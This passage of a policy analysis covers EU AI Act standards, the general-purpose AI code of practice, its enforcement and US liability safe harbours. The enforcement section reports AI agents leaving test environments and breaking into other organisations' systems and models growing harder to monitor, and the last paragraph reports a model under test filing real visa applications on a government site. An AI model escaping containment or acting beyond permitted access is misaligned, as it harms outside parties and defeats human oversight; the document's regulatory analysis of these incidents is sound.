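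### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC missed both the April 2025 deadline in the Commission's first request and the August 2025 deadline in its revised request. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the Act's requirements for two groups of systems. Requirements for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring and law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

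In the recitals, the legislators blame the late standards for a heavier compliance burden than expected, and also cite member states that had been slow to set up authorities and conformity assessment. The standards bodies were therefore not the only cause of the delay, but their timetable affected when the public would get the law's protection, even though firms are free to comply without standards.

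The delay also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. The high-risk requirements do not apply to a system that is already on the market when they take effect, unless its design changes significantly. A provider that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model after the deadline without meeting them. The exemption may be short-lived for software that its maker updates constantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

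Article 40 already applies, but firms have little need for the presumption until December 2027, because before then no authority can penalise a provider for lacking the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Firms may still adopt EN 18286 early to prepare or to reassure customers.

The other standards may not be ready in time. EN 18286 took a year to go from public enquiry draft to citation. At the same speed, a standard on logging or human oversight would have to enter public enquiry by the start of December 2026 to be cited when the duties begin, and firms would have no time to apply it before then. The risk management standard, on which much of the rest depends, was still a working draft in October 2025.

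### Self-assessment and the special presumptions

For biometric systems, following harmonised standards also changes who checks compliance. These systems include remote identification, emotion recognition, and the categorisation of people by their physical traits. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider of such a system that has applied harmonised standards may either assess itself or go to a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or if the provider has applied only part of them, a notified body must examine its quality management and technical documentation. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body is needed only for the restricted part. Providers in most of the other sensitive uses on the Act's list assess their own compliance whether or not they follow a standard. The 2026 amendments did not change these rules.

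EN 18286 does not give providers this choice, because the choice depends on standards for the essential requirements, and the Commission has not yet cited any. Once it has, a provider that applies them will benefit greatly from choosing self-assessment, which avoids the cost and delay of an outside examination. But the public then loses an independent check before sale on a kind of system that legislators considered risky enough to treat separately. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, but a provider that has applied the standards can still choose self-assessment.

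Makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI face a similar rule. Some product laws let manufacturers skip assessment by an outside notified body if they apply harmonised standards. Under the 2026 text, manufacturers of products with high-risk AI can do this only if they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the essential requirements of the AI Act. The text also clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself require the use of a notified body.

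Article 42 gives some providers a presumption without any harmonised standard. If a provider has trained and tested its system on data that reflect the setting where customers will use it, authorities presume that the system meets the Act's requirement to take account of that setting. For example, a provider that trained and tested a hospital triage tool on data from Finnish patients could claim the presumption in Finland, but probably not in Spain. This presumption comes closer than any other in the Act to rewarding a particular configuration, because it depends on where the system runs, but it applies whether or not anyone monitors the tool.

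Under Article 42, a system that holds a certificate or statement of conformity under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is also presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements that the document covers. The 2026 amendments left both rules in place and added a link to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products. A high-risk AI system that falls under that law and fulfils its conditions "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and legislators repeated it to make it easier to find. "Deemed" is stronger than "presumed", the word used in Article 40, and may leave an authority less room to prove that a system does not comply.

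The amendments also let AI standards create a presumption of conformity under other laws. They moved machinery from the main high-risk regime to the machinery regulation, which will get AI requirements by August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a machine that conforms to the AI Act's harmonised standards is also presumed to conform under the machinery rules. The Commission must ask the standards bodies for texts that help firms comply with the AI Act and a product law together.

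### Voluntary in law, harder to avoid in practice

The law does not require providers to follow harmonised standards. The drafters of EN 18286 give the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that develops its own technical solution from a detailed risk assessment. They note that legislators write essential requirements so that firms can demonstrate compliance even when no harmonised standard exists.

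The usual objection is that the other routes cost more. The fall detector maker has to write its own specification, justify it, and persuade an authority that may never have seen anything like it. A competitor that follows the standard buys a document and starts with the presumption of conformity. The Act itself also requires a biometrics provider that uses its own specification to pay for a notified body.

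The postponement is stronger evidence, because the European Parliament and Council justified it partly by the "significant increase in implementation costs" for firms when standards, common specifications and guidance were late. If working without standards had cost only a little more, they would have had much less reason to wait. However, the recitals give no figures, and the lack of national authorities would have caused difficulties even with every standard in place.

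The cost gap probably varies a lot between firms. A large developer with its own safety engineers and an unusual product may spend less on its own method than on adapting to a standard that other firms wrote. A firm of twenty people is unlikely to have that option. For smaller providers, harmonised standards are likely to work almost like binding rules, so it matters who writes them.

### Who writes the standards, and who can see them do it

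Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). ETUC is one of four organisations that EU law recognises as representatives of wider interests in standardisation, along with those for consumers (ANEC), small businesses (SBS) and the environment (ECOS). SBS chairs the working group that developed EN 18286, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance.

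EU grants help to pay for this. On average, ANEC receives €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. These organisations still struggle with how long the process takes and what it costs to take part.

Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint that a few large companies dominate the committee is hard to test. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts, but it holds no official figures. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. An "independent" expert could be a consultant with industry clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to disclose their clients. Even an accurate headcount would not show who does most of the drafting. The Commission also defends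 a large role for industry, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards.

Outsiders can learn little about how a draft standard was written. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only within participating organisations, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal a speaker's identity or affiliation without consent. Anyone can read and comment on the enquiry draft, but by then the committee has already made many of the choices.

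The Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in two judgments. In *James Elliott Construction*, it relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the standards bodies in detail and check their final drafts. The Commission has since revised its procedures and now publishes citations of harmonised standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because their legal effects make them part of EU law.

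Corporate Europe Observatory concluded from these rulings that the drafting process must be open too, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission answered in February 2026 and attached a summary by CEN and CENELEC of their transparency practices. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions fall outside the ruling, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. By the same reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law on 14 October 2026, so the Commission should now have to disclose it to anyone who asks. The argument is coherent, but under it the public gains a right to the text only after the decisions that shaped it have been made.

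The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In a letter from May, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman had already praised the Commission's constructive engagement. Two days after the decision, however, the Ombudsman announced a request that the Commission secure more openness from the organisations that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has no power over the technical content of a draft, but it sets the terms of each standardisation request, which already include six-monthly reports on who takes part. It could add a duty to publish experts' affiliations to its next request. Article 40 also provides for standards on general-purpose models, but the Commission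 had not requested any by October 2026.

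## The code of practice for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose AI models cannot claim a presumption of conformity because there is no harmonised standard to follow. The EU offers them a code of practice instead, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. A model is in this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

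### What signing is worth

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers may rely on a code to show that they meet these duties until a harmonised standard appears. Article 56 makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, responsible for getting codes written. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code of practice for general-purpose models is adequate.

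A provider that relies on the code still has to show that it complies. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025; safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". That wording would allow a rebuttable presumption, but the Act grants one only to harmonised standards. If the AI Office doubts a signatory's risk assessment, the signatory has to defend it. The code therefore sits between evidence of care and a rebuttable presumption on the earlier scale of protection.

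Signatories mainly gain simpler supervision. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, it focuses on whether they follow the code. For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office would also treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Signatories can also join a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code.

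A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. The guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps, which makes the code a benchmark even for non-signatories. They also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101, it must take commitments made under a code into account when it sets the amount, but the article doesn't specify by how much. If a developer faces a €200 million fine and the Commission takes off a tenth because of its commitments, signing saves it €20 million. In the earlier model, s is then 0.1, far below the one-third at which the firm in that example switched to monitored use. As with harmonised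 standards, signing leaves private claims for damages largely unaffected.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Kroet (2025) reported 26 first signatories in August 2025, so some have since dropped off. The safety chapter matters to only a few signatories, because most do not make models with systemic risk.

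Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission mainly offers signatories legal certainty, so a firm that thinks the code creates uncertainty has little reason to sign. Google signed despite its concern that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. None of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, is on the list of signatories.

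### What the safety chapter requires

The table compares the safety chapter with the five features of a monitored configuration.

| Feature | What signatories commit to |
|---|---|
| Responsible party | Name the people responsible for risk inside the company |
| Logs | No duty to log users' sessions |
| Detection | Monitor the model's capabilities and effects after release |
| Intervention or withdrawal | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable |
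| Reporting | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

The chapter lists eleven example methods for monitoring models after release, including privacy-preserving logging, bug bounties, user feedback, and watching public forums and known malware. Signatories must take the list into account but need not use any particular method. A provider that also sells products built on its model must monitor the model inside them, but it is not required to keep a record of each session.

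The rules for outside evaluators are more specific. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who respect certain limits, or delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. Evaluators can use this access to test a model's capabilities, but not to monitor how people use it.

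The AI Office is considering going further. In November 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access to a provider's staff and systems, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. One question for the workshop is whether these evaluators should see deployment logs and incident records. With that access, they could check whether a provider's monitoring detects anything.

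Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within fifteen. They must keep the documentation for at least five years.

The reporting deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, so a provider that searches less thoroughly may have to report less. To limit this, signatories must search police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and make it easy for users to report problems. The chapter states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This slightly reduces the disadvantage that liability law can create for providers that keep records, although the code cannot stop a claimant from using a report in court.

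The code has its own presumption that a signatory has fulfilled its duty to define clear responsibilities if it makes four appointments that suit the level of risk. A board committee oversees risk management. The executives who run research or products own the risks. Another executive, who does not run those activities, supports and monitors the work. An internal auditor or someone similar gives the board assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this as the measure within its commitment that most needs clarification, and offers a checklist. An inspector can confirm the appointments from an organisation chart, but cannot tell from it whether the monitoring executive can stop a release.

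### Models similar to one already judged safe

The code's requirements are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have been through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office and a finding that its risks are acceptable. The provider must know the reference model well enough to compare the two, which the code assumes if the provider built both. There must also be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

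The new model must then pass a separate comparison for each risk. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and must know of no difference in areas such as design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would probably raise the risk. The model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small increases that add no material risk. The provider must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors.

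If the model passes the comparison for a risk, the provider can skip outside evaluators for that risk, both before and after release. If it passes for every risk, the provider also does not have to update its report to the AI Office every six months or publish a summary of it. The provider still has to write the report, justify the comparison in it, and report serious incidents.

The rule works like a presumption, because a provider that proves simpler facts about benchmarks and safeguards can establish a conclusion about risk without the usual evidence. The relief depends on how the model is deployed as well as how capable it is. Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model that it hosts behind filters meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. If the developer then launches a cheaper model that scores lower on every benchmark, behind the same filters, the cheaper model qualifies. If the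 developer published the cheaper model's weights, users could remove the filters, and the model would probably no longer qualify, even though its scores had not changed.

However, the known configuration does not have to be monitored. A reference model from before July 2025 may never have been through the code's full assessment, and nobody has to keep logs of either model. The provider makes the comparison itself, although the AI Office can question it. If the reference model turns out to be dangerous, the provider has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped, and the newer model can stay in use in the meantime.

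*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the rule as broad and as one of the clauses that keep the code focused on the frontier. The rule is a sensible way to direct limited attention, since a model that outperforms every earlier one cannot qualify. But it also encourages providers to choose familiar models by reducing outside scrutiny of them.

### Hosted and open-weight release

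The code does not forbid open weights. Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed it and have all released open-weight models. Some of its rules are more lenient towards open release. The commitment to protect a model from theft ends when its weights become public, and it does not cover a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. A provider can also give evaluators access by publishing the weights. The Act itself exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from most documentation duties.

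For the most capable models, the code favours hosting the model over publishing its weights. Safeguards must suit the way the provider releases the model and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, further training that can remove them. The code's examples include filtering inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users, and withholding the weights at first. A provider that hosts its model can do all of this, but one that publishes the weights gives up most of these controls and has to be confident about the risks beforehand.

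Open-weight developers argue that releasing models openly is safer. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open models should be safer because many more people can examine them, and that they let customers keep control of their own data. Wide scrutiny should help find faults in a model, but it does much less to stop a user from deliberately misusing a private copy that nobody else can see.

An open-weight developer could add the stronger objection that the safety chapter applies to models, not to the systems that other firms build on them. Even if everyone who downloaded a model monitored its use properly, the developer would get little or no credit. The code is designed for developers that can monitor their own users, and it includes no simple way to give credit for monitoring by others.

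Public weights also make it easier for an authority to test a model, because it can download the model without asking the developer. This helps when the developer has not signed anything. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the JRC are testing such models alongside American and European systems.

### Enforcement since August 2026

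The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the regulation on how the Commission investigates. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

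It began by asking providers of the most advanced models around the world for information. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists questions about protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, what providers did with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. These questions closely follow the code's safety chapter.

OpenAI and Anthropic then received further requests, after AI agents at both companies left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed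 as a result, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

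Both companies had signed the whole code, but signing did not spare them. Nor did the AI Office accept the documents they offered, though it might have under a presumption of conformity. But these were serious and very public incidents. Signing may protect a firm better in routine supervision, where a regulator has to choose whom to question. Nobody outside the Commission can test this without knowing how often it has questioned Meta and other firms that did not sign.

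Signing may weaken one of the companies' defences. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. Others close to the case think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Signatories have promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, so a signatory that relied on the exemption would be arguing that the law did not require what it had promised to do. That argument could still succeed, because the Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the code alone.

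The Commission also needs people who can check what providers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called for full enforcement of the code. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, put the number of AI Office staff working on AI safety at 40.

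## Safe harbours from liability in United States law and their European counterpart

No US federal statute settles who pays when an AI system contributes to a disaster, so judges apply ordinary state tort law. Several states have also passed AI statutes that only their attorney general can enforce. A safe harbour can protect a firm from a tort suit or from an attorney general's action. Some American proposals would have stopped injured people from suing at all. Signing the EU code, by contrast, mainly changes how a regulator treats a provider and has almost no effect on private lawsuits.

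| Measure | What the firm must do | What it gets | Is monitoring a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 (never passed) | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report; not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | Immunity for the largest disasters | No, it only has to describe its monitoring |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act (repealed) | Follow a recognised risk framework; find and fix the violation | Defence against the attorney general | Partly |
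| Texas's 2025 AI law | Discover the violation through feedback, testing or internal review | Defence against the attorney general | Partly |
| Utah's 2025 chatbot law | File a safety policy with the state and follow it | Defence against claims of unlawful practice | Yes |
| California SB 813 (2025 bill) | Get a certificate from a private body | Protection in injury and property suits | Up to the private body |
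| California SB 53 | Meet a federal reporting rule that the state has designated | Counts as meeting the state's reporting duty | No |
| White House task force advice, November 2026 | Report incidents in good faith | Lighter regulatory penalties for a year or more | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No qualifying steps | No general safe harbour; breaking safety rules counts against the firm | Only where safety law requires it |

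### Immunity in Illinois

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would exempt developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" if they met certain conditions. It defines frontier models as those that took more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing to train.

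A harm is critical only if it kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help, or from the model itself, without meaningful human intervention, doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. If a gang used a model to attack a power grid but directed every step, the bill would probably not protect the developer, however many people died.

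Under these rules, a developer would face ordinary liability for an accident that seriously injured 99 people and possibly none for one that seriously injured 100. The 2025 proposal for private governance of frontier AI, described earlier, considered the opposite, with protection ending once the damage gets very large. The argument for shielding firms from the largest losses is that no company could pay them in full, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little incentive to take care. But in Shavell's model, a firm that can cause more harm than it can pay for already takes too little care, and removing the liability it does face makes this worse unless another rule replaces it.

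The other rule in SB 3444 was mostly a duty to publish. The developer had to put a safety protocol on its website, follow it until the model's release, and publish a short report of its test results at release. It could redact both documents for security or to protect trade secrets. The protection did not depend on following the protocol after release, which is when monitoring happens. If the developer deployed the model itself, the protocol had to describe how it would monitor for critical harm, but the bill set no minimum, so a promise to follow the news might have been enough. A developer that published a model's weights and did not host it could have left monitoring out of the protocol.

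Even these conditions did not apply if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The EU code also relaxes its requirements for models similar to one already judged safe, but under much stricter conditions.

A developer with a broadly similar protocol could also qualify through "deemed compliance". One route was to agree to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, effectively the code of practice. The other was to make an agreement with a federal agency under which the developer gave the agency access to its models, helped evaluate them, and let the government release information about evaluations of published models. The developer also had to certify this agreement to the state attorney general.

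Most of the large American developers had already done one or both. The largest, except Meta, had signed at least the safety chapter of the EU code. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI by mid-2026. The bill would therefore have rewarded these firms mainly for things they were doing anyway. It would also have given developers more legal protection for signing the code than the EU does. Read literally, the clause even treated such a developer as having met the condition about intent and recklessness, though a court would probably not read it that way.

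OpenAI testified for the bill. Its spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" (Tolomia 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*), and its witness argued against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The critics interviewed in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis 2026) focused on the standard of fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that the law usually doesn't consider a company's state of mind when it does something highly dangerous, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the publication duty a very weak requirement in exchange for near-total protection.

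PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, compares the bill with American law on oil spills and nuclear accidents, which holds companies liable whatever their intentions. The nuclear industry also has compulsory insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance too, because insurers would then have to work out how large the risks are. But Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is unlikely to work alone. A liability insurer pays what its customer owes, so if a statute removes the customer's liability, the insurer has no risk to price and no reason to inspect anyone's monitoring.

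The bill also had little public support. The Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, polled people in Illinois and found 90% against exempting AI companies from liability. The poll probably overstates the opposition, given the group's position and the wording of the question. But the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

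In May OpenAI told the state Senate that it did not support the safe harbour. It said people had mistaken its silence on that provision for an endorsement, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* Cunningham had earlier described the whole bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". The Senate extended the committee deadline four times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page records no vote.

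OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). SB 315 requires large developers to follow a published safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours and pay for independent audits. New York and California both dropped compulsory outside review from their laws before passing them. The earlier Illinois bill would have given firms immunity for publishing a protocol, whereas SB 315 requires a check on whether they follow it.

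### Defences against a state attorney general

Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered two weaker forms of protection. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. A firm that met the Act's specific duties, such as the annual impact assessment for deployers, gained a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. A firm that had broken the Act had an affirmative defence if it discovered the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and cured it. The firm also had to comply otherwise with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or with ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

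Colorado's law came closer to rewarding monitoring than Illinois's did, because a firm has to look for its own violations to find them and the NIST framework covers monitoring after deployment. Colorado was also more generous than the EU in one respect, since it accepted ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission had found unsuitable for a presumption under the AI Act.

No firm ever used either protection, because Colorado repealed the Act before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations about its complexity, and legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. xAI then sued to block it, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the court considered the case. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the Act with narrower rules that take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced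 by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new law removed the duty of reasonable care and the defences together. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the defences matters less than it appears, because clearer obligations reduce the need for them. Under the 2024 Act, a bank that used AI to rank loan applicants could not know in advance whether a court would find its care reasonable, and following the NIST framework was a way to settle the question. Under the new law, the bank has to tell applicants that it uses the system, explain a refusal within 30 days, keep records for three years and offer human review where commercially reasonable. It needs no defence if it sent the notices, and its risk framework would not be a sensible excuse for forgetting them. In the terms of the earlier model, the baseline liability that came from the vague duty has gone,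 so a safe harbour has nothing left to reduce.

Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the bank, but the 2024 protections covered only actions by the attorney general, not lawsuits by rejected applicants. In applicants' lawsuits, the new law divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and generally exempts a developer from liability if its customer used the system in an unintended way.

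The change probably weakened the case for monitoring. Shook, Hardy & Bacon expect that many firms had already adopted procedures to comply with the old law and must now decide whether to keep them. The new law has one small safe harbour, which gives a firm 60 days to correct a violation and avoid a penalty. This provision lasts until 2030 and can exclude knowing or repeated violations. But the 60 days start when the attorney general sends a notice, whereas the 2024 defence rewarded a firm for finding the problem itself.

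Texas has a defence like Colorado's, but for a much narrower duty. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to do certain things, such as incite self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing, following state guidelines, or an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework. It also escapes liability if someone else used its system for the prohibited purpose.

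The defence adds little protection because the duty is so easy to meet. A company that never meant its chatbot to incite self-harm has not broken the Act, and one that did would know its own intent without red-teaming. The rule about misuse by others may even reduce the incentive to monitor customers, since the developer is protected whether or not it monitors them. The Texas law comes closest to monitored use in its regulatory sandbox, which lets a firm test an AI system for up to 36 months with some state rules suspended. In return, the firm must send the state quarterly reports on performance, risks and user feedback.

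Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots has the most demanding conditions of the enacted statutes. A supplier has an affirmative defence in certain actions for unlawful or unprofessional practice if it wrote a policy, filed it with the state's consumer protection division, kept the required documentation and was following the policy at the time. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development and review, how the supplier tests the chatbot before and after release, how users can report harmful conversations, and how the supplier responds in real time when someone is in acute danger.

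Four of the five features of a monitored configuration appear here in some form. The supplier is identifiable, the policy includes detection and intervention, and the documentation covers the models and data behind the product, though it does not log each conversation. The supplier does not have to report incidents to the state. It also writes its own policy, so the protection is only as good as its promises. But a supplier that breaks a promise loses the defence, even if the promise was about monitoring after release. That makes Utah's condition much stronger than the one in SB 3444.

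### Certificates from private bodies

Private certification is meant to avoid writing the conditions into a statute that soon goes out of date. In 2019 Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI safety. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators. Each AI company would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulators could compete on method, but the government would withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the target.

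California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary certification scheme for AI. The attorney general would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had legal protection in the resulting lawsuit. The bill did not pass in 2025.

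The main weakness is that the company chooses and pays its certifier, and so may look for a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. That could work for car accidents, which happen often enough to count. It works badly for the disasters that worry legislators most, because a lenient certifier may have as clean a record as a strict one until a disaster happens. Nobody can tell in advance whether certified use would be monitored, since each certifier would decide how much logging and detection to require.

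Other legislators have adopted private verification without some or all of the liability protection offered in exchange. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification organisations in 2026, after dropping an earlier plan to license them, and Connecticut's legislature passed a bill for a voluntary pilot. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would make large developers hire a licensed verifier within a year and every six months after that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes the draft's fines of up to $1 million a day and extra audits at CAISI's request. The draft would suspend state laws on model development for three years, but not laws of general application, so ordinary tort claims should remain available. A developer would therefore pay for the verifier and remain liable, which would give it a reason to want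 a verifier that finds problems.

### Accepting a federal rule in California

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier AI, accepts compliance with other rules much more cautiously than SB 3444 did. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict. If a developer then declares that it will follow those federal standards, the state treats it as complying.

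The substitution affects only the reporting duty, so the developer still has to publish and follow a safety framework. If it then fails to meet the federal standard, it also breaks California law. Under the Illinois bill, a developer only had to agree to be bound by the outside rules, and the bill did not specify what would happen if the developer later ignored them. SB 53 saves a company from reporting twice but does not change its liability to anyone it harms, so it is a weak incentive but also does little damage.

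The federal draft of June 2026 has the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines and would be an obvious candidate for designation if Congress enacted it. Existing federal practice would be harder to designate because companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report when an AI system gets out of control (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 30 November 2026).

### From a demand for reports to an offer of leniency

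Federal policy on such incidents changed direction within about five weeks. At the end of September 2026 President Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and signed a non-binding accord with leading AI companies on outside audits and safeguards. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but had found the real one. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

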